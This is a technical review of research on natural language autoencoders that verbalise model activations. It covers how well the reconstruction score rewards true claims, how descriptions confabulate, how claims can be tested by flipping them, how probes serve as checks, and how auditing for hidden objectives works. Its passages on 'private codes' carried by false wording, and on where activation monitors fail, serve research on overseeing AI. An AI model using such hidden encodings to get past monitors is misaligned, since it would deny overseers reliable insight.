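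Training also never requires V to write something that would rule out a similar but false description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested the consequences with a released NLA. The correct description gave a better reconstruction than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It gave a better reconstruction than versions of itself with one false claim only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), which isn't clearly better than the 50% expected by chance.

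### True information that earns no reward

The score can also fail to reward a true statement, even if R is the best possible reconstructor. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove this by working out the lowest error any reconstructor could achieve.

Many different activations can lead V to write the same description z. Let H be one of them, chosen at random, and let μ(z) be their mean. R receives only z, so it has to give the same answer u for all of them. Both H and u have length 1, so the squared distance between them is

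‖H − u‖² = ‖H‖² + ‖u‖² − 2H·u = 2 − 2H·u

The average over all the possible activations is 2 − 2μ(z)·u. To make this as small as possible, u should point in the same direction as μ(z), which makes the product μ(z)·u equal to the length of μ(z). This gives

lowest possible average error = 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

If all the activations that lead to z point in nearly the same direction, their mean has a length close to 1 and the error is close to 0. If they cancel out, the mean has length 0 and the error is 2. The error depends only on the mean, so a detail that narrows down the possible activations without changing their mean does not improve V's score.

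Lek and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely two-dimensional activations that point east, west, north and south. The first two rows of the table are their example, and the other two are added for comparison.

| Description | Activations still possible | Their mean | Lowest average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some direction" | All four | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | East, west | (0, 0) | 2 |
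| "East or north" | East, north | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |
| "East" | East | (1, 0) | 0 |

"Horizontal" rules out half the possibilities but doesn't reduce R's average squared error. If R outputs east, the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, averaging 2. If it outputs north, the squared error is always 2. "East or north" also rules out half the possibilities, but it cuts the error by more than two-thirds because its two directions are closer together.

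Real activations have thousands of dimensions and are unlikely to cancel out exactly, so most true details will improve the reconstruction at least slightly, though many may improve it very little. The price in the soup problem is probably one of these, since changing it moved the activation by less than an NLA's usual error.

The formula also shows that the lowest possible error doesn't depend on whether the descriptions are true. The mean μ(z) depends on which activations V writes z for, not on what z means in English. If V swapped the words "Canadian" and "Finnish" in all its descriptions, each new description would correspond to the same set of activations as the one it replaced, so the lowest possible error would be the same.

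### Starting from false descriptions

Researchers tested how much the warm start matters by changing what Claude wrote for it. They used Anthropic's released code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, with a fifth of the usual number of documents. For one NLA, they told Claude to work out the features it would normally list and then write related but entirely false statements. When the text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

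After training, the researchers ran both NLAs on 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions into claims and scored how true each one was of the text. The researchers call such claims "plausible" rather than "true" because nobody knows what would be true of Qwen's internal computation.

| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE when R reads Claude's text, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
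| FVE of the full NLA, after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The normal NLA and the one that learned from false descriptions end up with almost the same FVE, so nobody could tell them apart by FVE alone. But the normal one makes about eleven times as many plausible claims. Joint training also cut the normal NLA's share of plausible claims by nearly two-thirds.

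The researchers suggest two reasons why false descriptions score so well. The first is that a few correct words produce most of the score. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly. In one example, it attached an invented fact about Japanese pottery to the real last word, "wheat". An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each of Claude's descriptions, which is about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Bazzani and Mossing found something similar with another model, Qwen3-8B, where a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, and no description, reached 0.64. Quoting the end of the text could therefore be enough to reach the range that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report for their finished NLAs.

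The other explanation is that the falsehoods are systematic. Claude's false statements about a textile workshop still concern textiles, and R can learn which kinds of text produce which kinds of falsehood. For a passage on strength training, the NLA with the false warm start wrongly described a book about designing exercise books, but the description was still about exercise.

In a quick follow-up, the researchers used a warm start that trained V to quote the last 64 tokens. V couldn't recover them accurately, and the FVE after the warm start was only 0.19. Joint training raised it to 0.67, although V was inventing passages that often had the right topic or tone but the wrong details. Quotations, summaries and falsehoods all led to about the same score.

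Two other changes had little lasting effect. In one, the researchers ended each of Claude's descriptions with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." V learned to add this sentence to everything it wrote, but joint training removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. In the other, they had Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions, often as metaphors. After 100 steps, 9% of V's descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did.

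The researchers' explanation is that V can use only 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help R tell them apart. The invented history of the textile craft is also false, but it varies with the text, so R can use it. Joint training removes uninformative wording whether or not it's true.

These results come from one small, fairly old model and a small dataset. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 is much more accurate. Judges rated about 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about specific details as true. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than either NLA in the table. The accuracy figures aren't directly comparable because the judges and texts were different.

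### More useful and less accurate

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim that descriptions become more informative as FVE rises, but not that the objective enforces faithfulness. They support the claim with five tests in which they know roughly what an activation should contain. Scores on all five improved with training for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. The Opus 4.6 NLA, for example, went from 83% to 86% on classification. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, and the writing in the descriptions got steadily worse.

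Lek and colleagues examined the same trends in NLAs they trained for three open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. A judge model answered questions about the text using only the description, checked the description's claims against the text, and counted writing faults such as contradictions and repetition.

The usefulness test pairs similar texts that have different answers to the same question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" are paired with the question "Who lent the book?" The judge answers once from the right description and once from the description of the other text. The score is the log ratio of the probabilities it gives the correct answer in the two cases. A description that mentions only that a book was lent scores zero.

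This score rose from 0.6–1.1 at the warm start to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred steps. At 1.2, the correct answer is typically about three times as likely with the right description as with the wrong one, and at 2.4 about eleven times. The descriptions became more useful, but by less than the score suggests, because most of the increase came from the wrong descriptions becoming more misleading. With the right description, the typical probability of the correct answer rose from roughly 60–67% to 68–82%, compared with 50% for guessing.

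Accuracy fell as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues combined the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing faults into one index, which correlated with FVE over training at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. A rising FVE is therefore no sign that confabulation is falling. The correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation, since correlations this high are common between any two quantities that rise during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims stayed level. The results may differ because of the models, the warm-start summaries or the judges.

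One of Lek and colleagues' examples shows that a description can be wrong but still useful. The source text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the singer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gives his "actual full name" as Kristopher Ellis, then offers two more names. All three are invented, but a reader can tell from the description that the text reveals someone's real name.

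Lek and colleagues count a claim about the text as unsupported if the text neither states nor implies it, so an unsupported claim can still be true. If the activation for "Alice closed the door and sat down" contained Alice's nationality, a verbalizer's correct claim that she is "Canadian" would count as unsupported. The measure would therefore penalise the kind of information that makes reading activations worthwhile. Such information is unlikely to account for most unsupported claims, though, because an NLA that gives three different names for the same man is not reporting information from the target model.

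### Rewarding more than the mean

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, changes what R has to do. R receives the description together with a copy of the activation that has random noise added, and it has to separate the two. If x is the activation after a fixed rescaling and ε is the noise, the noisy copy is

x_t = a·x + b·ε, where a² + b² = 1

When b is large, the copy is mostly noise. V's reward depends on how well R identifies the noise, summed over a wide range of noise levels.

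In the example with four directions, suppose the true activation points east but the noisy copy lies about halfway between east and north. Without a description, the best guess is between the two. The description "horizontal" rules out north, so the guess moves towards east and the error falls. Across all noise levels, an ideal reconstructor would gain about 0.69 from learning whether the direction is horizontal or vertical, although this information does not improve the standard score. The gain equals the natural logarithm of 2, which is the value of halving the number of possibilities.

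The table compares Flow-NLA with Lek and colleagues' standard NLAs and with the ones Anthropic released. The first three result columns show how well the judge could use the description alone to identify properties of the text, choose the true continuation from ten options, and predict whether the target would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

| Target | NLA | Text properties | Continuation | Target's response | Unsupported claims | Writing faults per description |
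|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released | 79.4% | 98.0% | 82.7% | 92.6% | 2.45 |
| | Standard | 79.7% | 97.6% | 74.9% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 96.6% | 72.9% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.4% | 83.1% | 1.78 |
| | Standard | 84.2% | 96.2% | 82.4% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 96.2% | 84.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 96.0% | 73.6% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
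| | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 95.4% | 69.6% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA's descriptions are about as useful as those of the standard NLAs and contain fewer unsupported claims, but most of their claims are still unsupported. The difference arises mainly because standard training raises the share of unsupported claims after the warm start, while Flow-NLA keeps it near or below its level at that point.

It also isn't clear why the new reward helps. The proof about the mean explains why standard training neglects some true information, but it doesn't imply that rewarding this information will reduce false claims. Lek and colleagues treat that as an empirical question. They acknowledge that their reward could still favour unsupported wording, because it measures how well a description predicts the activation without using the text. They also say that differences in how they ran the models make it harder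 to attribute the results to the new reward alone.

### Rewarding accurate claims

A more direct approach is to reward accurate claims. Bazzani and Mossing did this in the short final training phase that made their NLA less sensitive to injected concepts. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the text up to the activation, four possible continuations written by a model, and a group of V's descriptions. It gives each description a score s from 1 to 9 for accuracy, and the reward becomes

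reward = −(reconstruction error) + β(s − 5)/4

With β set to 0.0213, accuracy accounts for about half of the variation in the reward. This phase lasts only 50 steps and follows 500 steps of normal training.

In an earlier attempt, penalising false claims throughout training made the descriptions vague. One test document announces an event for students of Korean, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The NLA trained without the penalty placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA trained with it described the document as an "academic event or presentation announcement", probably at a university, which is true but would fit thousands of other documents. After the short version of the training, a judge's vagueness score was 3.6, up from 3.2.

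The accuracy reward applies only to claims that the judge can check against the text or its continuations. Claims about the model's inner state are neither rewarded nor penalized, so this training does not directly make them more accurate. If V correctly reported that Alice was Canadian when the text didn't say so, the claim would go unrewarded at best, and the judge might treat it as an invented detail. Lek and colleagues raise the same concern about using the source text in training, which they expect to steer descriptions away from information that only the activation contains.

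### Abilities that decline with longer training

Bazzani and Mossing also tracked how the NLAs' abilities changed over 500 steps of joint training, averaged over 12 runs. Everything they measured improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words and injected concepts for most of the training, but they got worse at dating books, as described earlier, and at naming a plausible method for solving a maths problem.

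Two other abilities levelled off: estimating a blogger's age and detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. To test the second, the researchers gave Qwen 31 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked one option. The square marked the correct option in the first 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. The researchers then removed the hint to see whether Qwen's last answer changed, and a judge had to predict the result from the NLA's description.

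Bazzani and Mossing offer three possible explanations for the different patterns. Where an ability levels off, the activation may contain no more information. Where it declines, the information may be there but contribute little to reconstruction, so V replaces it with something that contributes more. Where it is still improving, V may still be learning. The second explanation fits Lek and colleagues' result, because a detail that hardly changes the mean adds hardly any reward. The decline in maths is harder to interpret, because the judge only checked whether the method was plausible, and a verbalizer could have invented a plausible one.

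Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that when they turned NLA verbalizers into activation oracles, further NLA training didn't always produce a better oracle, and the warm-start version sometimes beat later ones. An auditor who chooses the NLA with the highest FVE could therefore get one that does the intended task worse than an earlier version would. To find the best stopping point, the auditor would need a separate test with known answers.

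### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction couldn't certify an explanation even if V never got the text wrong. They distinguish identifying an activation, which means saying enough to pick it out, from characterising it, which means saying what it does in the model. Their example is a two-part description, in which the state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news.

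If the first part already gives R everything it needs, R would rebuild the activation equally well whether the second part explained the state correctly, was missing, or wrongly described the model as estimating the reader's social class. All three descriptions would get the same score.

This is an idealised case, and Šekrst and Geld accept that words about an internal state's function can change the reconstruction. They argue that the score then depends on where those words move the vector, whether or not they are true. In another of their examples, a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first suggests how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. If R used only what the two phrases have in common, both would get the same score.

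The argument is right about what the score can establish. It doesn't show that NLAs' claims about function are usually wrong, and researchers can check some of these claims without editing the model's activations. For example, they can compare the claim "The model expects the name of a country next" with the model's actual probabilities for the next word.

Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for using NLA descriptions as evidence. Researchers should test at least a sample of the claims about function by intervening on the model. They should report these claims separately from the ones that identify the activation, so that readers know which part the reconstruction score supports. The more serious a mistake would be, the more testing they should do before relying on a claim.

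They also want researchers to publish the error rate for claims about the text and treat it as the minimum error rate for claims about the model's processing. The first rate is a useful warning, but the evidence doesn't show that it is a minimum. Claims about processing are harder to check, but that alone doesn't make them wrong more often.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already treat descriptions as hypotheses, reading them for recurring themes and looking for confirmation elsewhere. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before anything in the message clearly suggested it. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions kept mentioning the language the model was about to use and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected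 that the training data contained prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, and they later found such data.

The reconstruction score played no part in confirming this hypothesis. Šekrst and Geld object that auditors often won't have evidence like the faulty training data to look for. A model's belief that it is being tested is one such case. In the audit of the model with a hidden objective, the answer was known only because researchers had given the model that objective.

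## Testing single claims in a description

An NLA's description usually contains several claims, but the reconstruction score is one number for all of them. Suppose an NLA describes the activation from Alice's hockey sentence as "a sports story about a woman named Alice, set in Toronto". The reconstructor may be able to rebuild a vector close to h from the sport and the name alone. Mentioning Toronto then makes little difference to the score, so the description scores well whether or not the activation holds anything about Toronto.

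Unsupported claims are common even in descriptions that score well. In tests of four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, Lek and colleagues found that between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the source text or lacked support in it. An auditor who wants to rely on one sentence therefore needs evidence about that sentence. Researchers have tried to get this evidence by editing one claim at a time and measuring how much the reconstruction changes.

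### Deleting a claim

The simplest edit is to remove the claim. If z is the description and z₋ is the same description without the claim c, then

cost of deleting c = ‖h − R(z₋)‖² − ‖h − R(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 to measure how much deleting a claim from a description worsens the reconstruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims about the source text and judged whether each one was true. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting a claim related to the text's subject worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one.

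Both trends were noisy on individual texts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. One likely reason is repetition within a description. If a description refers to Korean history in four places, deleting one of them barely affects the reconstruction, even though the claim is true. Deleting a false claim can also make the reconstruction worse if part of the claim is right. The NLA's description of a text about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a particular set of royal annals, but this claim still helps to identify the subject.

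The average may also reflect how specific the claims are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sorted claims into themes ("content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records"), named entities (a historical figure called Jungjong) and specific details, such as an alleged quotation. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. A theme probably affects more of the activation than a detail, so deleting true claims may have a larger effect partly because true claims are more often about themes. Comparing true and false claims of the same specificity would remove this problem.

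Claims that recur across tokens are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this by running the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counting how often each claim in the final description also appeared in the earlier ones. They give recurring claims more weight in audits. But neighbouring activations hold much of the same information, so the ten descriptions aren't independent evidence. A verbalizer can also repeat a mistake, and themes recur more easily than details.

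Relying on repetition can also make an auditor discard true claims. When Bazzani and Mossing applied their NLAs to models with a secret word, the descriptions mentioned the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. An auditor who ignored every claim that appeared at only one or two positions could miss the secret.

### Which paragraph carries the score

A researcher working with the released NLA for Gemma 3 12B deleted whole paragraphs instead of single claims. Almost all of this NLA's descriptions have three paragraphs. The first gives the kind of document and its subject, the second quotes and explains some of the surrounding text, and the third describes the last token and what is likely to follow it. The researcher generated descriptions for 20,000 tokens from general text and 20,000 from chats. Deleting the third paragraph increased the reconstruction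 error much more than deleting the first two together.

Most of the score therefore depends on the part that an auditor needs least, since anyone can read the last token in the text. The format probably comes from the warm start, because the prompt for Claude's summaries required the final item to describe the very end of the text. The earlier paragraphs still have some effect on the reconstructor, since replacing paragraphs with ones from a randomly chosen description was consistently worse than deleting them.

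A related experiment used reinforcement learning to train verbalizers for Qwen3-8B with a penalty on the length of their descriptions. The reconstructor stayed fixed, but the results were similar when the researcher repeated two of the runs and trained the reconstructor too. With a very small penalty, the descriptions were 28% shorter and FVE hardly changed. With a slightly larger one, they were about 40% shorter and FVE fell by only 0.015. Some of the reduction came from terser wording, so this doesn't show that 40% of the claims were unnecessary. Under the largest penalty, the descriptions usually shrank to a few words repeated from the end of the text.

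### Flipping a claim

Deleting a claim also makes the description shorter and may make it less coherent, and either change could affect the reconstruction. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto instead replaces the claim with a false alternative and keeps everything else the same, so "a Canadian player" might become "a Finnish player".

Dingeto's score r compares the rebuilt vector with the activation:

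r(z) = (cos(R(z), h) − f) / (1 − f)

Here f is the average cosine between rebuilt vectors and activations that don't belong to them. A score of 0 is what chance would give, and a score of 1 is a perfect reconstruction. If z′ is the description with only claim c flipped, then

grounding of c = r(z) − r(z′)

The claim counts as grounded if this drop is larger than a threshold τ. If flipping "Canadian" lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.80, the drop is 0.04, so the claim is grounded at τ = 0.02 but not at τ = 0.05.

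Dingeto applied this test to the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary web text. The descriptions had an average score of 0.84, and a language model picked out 1,517 specific claims in them. At τ = 0.05, only 2.1% of the claims (about 32) were grounded. The share was 4.2% at τ = 0.02 and 1.6% at τ = 0.10.

Dingeto calls these figures lower bounds because reconstruction isn't very sensitive to single claims. In a control, Dingeto added candidate topics to descriptions and ranked them by how much they improved the reconstruction. This method succeeded only 28% of the time in recovering a topic that the activation was known to encode. If the flip test missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share at τ = 0.05 would be about 7.5% instead of 2.1%. This estimate is rough because the test may be more or less sensitive to details than to topics.

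The 2% figure also combines two problems. The reconstructor may ignore a true detail, or the verbalizer may have invented the detail. In a separate check, Dingeto found that about 75% of the claims in randomly sampled descriptions were false. If a description wrongly calls Alice Finnish, changing this to "Swedish" replaces one false claim with another, so there is little reason to expect the reconstruction to get worse. Measuring how often the reconstructor uses true details would require testing only true claims.

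The result depends heavily on the quality of the edits. The language model that writes them sometimes also changes the text around the claim, which further damages the reconstruction. Of the two models Dingeto compared, one made valid edits 68.4% of the time and the other 99.3%. The first model's oversized edits inflated the apparent grounding about sevenfold, which would turn 2% into nearly 15%. A method that takes less compute avoids the problem by replacing the claim's words with neutral filler. It agreed almost perfectly with the flip test about which claims were grounded (AUC 0.997).

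Dingeto also tried two training methods that rewarded the verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward went up, but the share of grounded claims at τ = 0.05 was 2.5% with one method and 2.0% with the other, neither clearly different from 2.1%. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted. Choosing the most accurate of five descriptions lowered the share of false claims only from 75% to 69%.

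### Grounded is not the same as true

The flip test measures whether the reconstructor depends on a claim, but the claim may still be false. To compare dependence with truth, Dingeto built stories from a template so that the right answer was known exactly. Each story gives a character's name, a place and an object, followed by a fixed sentence. The character then does an activity and finds something. Dingeto trained small target models on 120,000 of these stories and read the activation at the fixed sentence. This activation can hold the name, place and object, but not the activity or the thing found, because those come later.

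In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. In the NLA's description, she is at a market with a mirror, and later she paints and finds a shell. Only the name is right, but the description's reconstruction score is 0.94. The table sorts some of its claims by truth and grounding, and lists the drop in score after each claim is flipped.

| | True | False |
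|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | "forest" (0.32) | "mirror" (0.11) |
| **Not grounded** | "Mia" (0.01) | "shell" (0.00) |

The top-left example comes from the same story but a different target model, which Dingeto had trained to keep such facts easy to read. The description for that model correctly places Mia in the forest.

One claim in the description is that Mia is carrying a mirror. Changing "mirror" to another object lowers the score from 0.94 to 0.83. This drop of 0.11 is above the threshold of 0.05, so the claim is grounded, meaning that the word "mirror" helps the reconstructor rebuild the activation. But the claim is false, because Mia has a compass in the story.

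By contrast, changing "Mia", the only true claim in the NLA's description, lowers the score by just 0.01. An auditor who kept only grounded claims would discard "Mia" and keep the mirror, the market and the painting, which are all false.

### Private codes

A reconstructor can learn to rely on false wording if the verbalizer uses it consistently, such as writing "mirror" for stories that contain a compass. Dingeto calls this a private code when only the reconstructor that trained with the verbalizer can use it.

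The claim that Mia paints is an even clearer sign that the words don't have their ordinary English meanings. The activation comes from a point in the text before the activity appears, so it can't contain that information. Yet changing "paint" lowers the score by 0.14. The word probably encodes something else about the activation.

To check whether such wording is private, Dingeto trained a second reconstructor that never received this verbalizer's descriptions. Between 53% and 89% of the claims in the affected parts of the template were grounded with the original reconstructor, compared with 8% to 23% with the independent one. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop was not simply due to the second reconstructor being worse. Another independent reconstructor, trained on descriptions with different sentence structures, gave nearly the same results.

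Three of the five runs in which Dingeto found private codes used these stories, and the other two used stories about a marketplace. In the affected parts of the template, the share of claims that were grounded was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true. Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text, showed a similar mismatch. Of its NLA's claims that a particular word was in the recent text, 48% were grounded at τ = 0.02 but only 6% were true. This is consistent with a private code, but the mismatch alone doesn't show that another reconstructor would fail to use the same words.

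The evidence from larger released NLAs points the other way, at least for codes that depend on exact wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrases and French translations cost little FVE. Dingeto also changed the Qwen NLA's descriptions in several ways and measured the score again:

| Change to the description | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
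| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

The score stays mostly intact under changes that keep the meaning and drops to almost nothing when the content words are removed. Shuffling the words lowers the score a lot, but it also destroys much of the ordinary meaning, so the drop isn't good evidence of a code.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Kevin Denamganaï had an outside model paraphrase descriptions of 60 conversations. He measured how much each paraphrase changed the rebuilt vector, as a percentage of the change caused by swapping in the description of a different activation. The typical paraphrase caused 2.1% of that change, while shuffling the words caused 15.2%. But 5% of the paraphrases caused more than 25%, although a judge model had rated them as keeping the meaning. People can't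 tell from the text which paraphrases will do this, so some dependence on particular wording may remain.

Two other rewrites by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reduced FVE substantially. One removed contradictions to make the description coherent, and the other compressed it to two or three sentences. The researchers reasonably attribute the losses to missing information, but the loss from the first rewrite suggests that the reconstructor was getting useful information from some false claims, since contradictory claims can't all be true.

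More importantly, a paraphrase test would probably miss the kind of code Dingeto found in the artificial stories. A French translation of "carrying a mirror" still mentions a mirror, and the reconstructor might rebuild the compass activation from it just as well. Paraphrasing can reveal a code that depends on spelling, punctuation or unusual word choice, but it can't reliably reveal one that depends on the meaning of a false claim, because a good paraphrase keeps that meaning.

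An independent reconstructor would be a better test for released NLAs. In the closest existing experiment, Audrey Anurin gave descriptions from one model's NLA to another model's reconstructor. According to Denamganaï, the descriptions remained usable, but reconstruction worsened by roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from joint training. Private codes or ordinary differences between the two models could each explain some of that loss. Training a second reconstructor for the same target, on descriptions from another source, would help distinguish these explanations.

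### Comparing a description with a false rival

An auditor often has to decide which of two accounts of an activation is right. Denamganaï's test has the reconstructor rebuild a vector from each account, then picks the account whose vector is closer to the real activation. The activations came from Qwen2.5-7B near the end of 40 chat conversations, and a released NLA described them.

The original descriptions won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but only 60.2% of comparisons with rivals that contained one false claim, where chance is 50%. A language model wrote these rivals, keeping almost all of the original wording. The only change in one rival was from a user's interest in "trademark" compliance to an interest in "copyright" compliance.

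The geometry explains why the reconstructor has so little to go on. The vector rebuilt from the original description already misses the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves the rebuilt vector by about 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost perpendicular to the existing error. For angles this small, Pythagoras's theorem gives a good estimate of the new error:

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

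The error therefore grows by only 0.06 degrees, which matches the average that Denamganaï measured for rival descriptions with one false claim. Light paraphrases that kept every claim increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much. So the reconstructor's error would usually be lower for a description with one false claim than for an accurate description in slightly different words.

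The 60.2% comes from only 35 conversations. The sample was smaller than planned because the judge model confirmed a change of meaning in only 48% of the one-claim rivals. The 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the reconstructor might be no better than guessing at recognising the false claim, or it might be right almost three times out of four. If the true rate were 60%, an experiment would need about 120 conversations to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from guessing. All the results also come from one NLA, one layer and one position in each conversation.

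Denamganaï sees some evidence of a weak signal. When the edits mechanically replaced one word, without being designed to make a claim false, the original won 48% to 51% of the time, so the reconstructor did slightly better when the edit changed the meaning. In paired comparisons, this advantage was borderline, with p-values of 0.048, 0.096 and 0.075 for rivals with one, two and four changed claims. Denamganaï had predicted the opposite, that fluent false rivals would be harder to reject than mechanical edits.

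The test also assumes that the NLA's original description is true, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Lek and colleagues found that the text contradicted or didn't support 92.6% of the claims made by the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Their texts were different, but many of the original claims in Denamganaï's test were probably false too. If the user's question had been about patents, both "trademark" and "copyright" would be wrong, and even a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer the original. The 60.2% may therefore understate how well the reconstructor can recognise a true claim.

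On the other hand, the test compares each account with the actual activation, which gives the reconstructor an advantage over a human auditor, who has only the description. A better version would first check the original claims against the conversation, then write rivals only for the true ones.

All the rivals concern facts about the conversation, such as what the user asked. A person or another model could check most of these by reading the conversation, without an NLA, although Denamganaï did not run that comparison. Auditors care more about what the model plans or intends. Denamganaï did not test such claims, because that requires knowing the model's internal state by some other means.

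## Using probes as an independent check

Flipping a claim in a description barely changes the reconstruction error, so an auditor can't use the error to determine whether Alice is Canadian or Finnish. A probe can test this directly because it is a small classifier that takes the activation as input, not the description. It also learns only from labelled examples, so it has no general knowledge about hockey players to draw on.

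### Training a probe

To check the claim that Alice is Canadian, a researcher would collect sentences about thousands of other people whose countries are known. The researcher runs the target model on each sentence and copies h from the same layer and a comparable position. A linear probe then turns each h into a probability for every country:

p = softmax(Ah + b)

Here A contains one row of weights per country, b contains one number per country, and softmax converts the resulting scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If h has 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 adjustable values for each country. Training adjusts these values to make the correct countries more probable. The researcher tests the probe on people it wasn't trained on before applying it to Alice's activation.

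If the probe gives "Canada" a high probability, h contains evidence for the claim. That evidence may just be a trace of the word "hockey", because a probe can exploit the input text as easily as a verbalizer can. Denamganaï makes the more general point that a monitor reading activations can outperform one reading the transcript, but only on claims that the transcript leaves open.

A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect, and someone has to label the training data. A verbalizer's explanation can include things nobody thought to look for, so it works well to take claims from the verbalizer and test the important ones with probes.

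### When the probe and the description disagree

| | Description includes the claim | Description omits the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe detects it** | The activation supports the claim, though the verbalizer may have got it from somewhere else | The verbalizer failed to report it, or left it out for lack of space |
| **Probe doesn't detect it** | The verbalizer probably guessed or invented it, unless the probe is too weak | The activation probably lacks it, unless both methods missed it |

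Agreement on one activation can be a coincidence. A verbalizer that describes every athlete as Canadian will agree with the probe about Alice. Comparing the verbalizer and the probe over many activations is a better test because it shows whether the description changes when the probe's output does.

An omission can result from the verbalizer's threshold for answering "Yes". Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test of whether a model was flattering its user, one oracle's answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated the flattering cases from the others with an AUC of 0.83, so the oracle had extracted much of the information missing from its written answers.

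Barez and colleagues note that when a probe fails to detect a claim, the information may be absent or the probe may not be expressive enough. The probe may also have had too few training examples, as with the logistic probe that Li and colleagues trained on only 160 invented people.

Dingeto took 316 false claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and looked for the true value of each in the model's activations. One method was a linear probe, and the other was the model's own output layer, which turns activations into scores for the next word. At the layer the NLA reads, the probe ranked the true value among the top 50 words in 4.7% of cases, and the output layer did so in 0.6%. Six layers later, the figures were 6.0% and 10.1%. Each method therefore misses some information that the other can find. But neither recovered most of the true values, which suggests that the NLA was usually filling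 in details the activation no longer held.

Verbalizers are unlikely to outperform probes by much on narrow questions. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles further on a set of specific tasks, the oracles consistently failed to outperform simple linear probes.

### Whether the probe learned the task by itself

A probe with enough capacity can score well by memorising, even if the model doesn't represent the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, using 45 possible tags. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those instead. "Dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. ELMo has no reason to represent these arbitrary tags, so the probe has to memorise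 which word has which tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predict parts of speech equally well, but the largest learns the random tags almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words.

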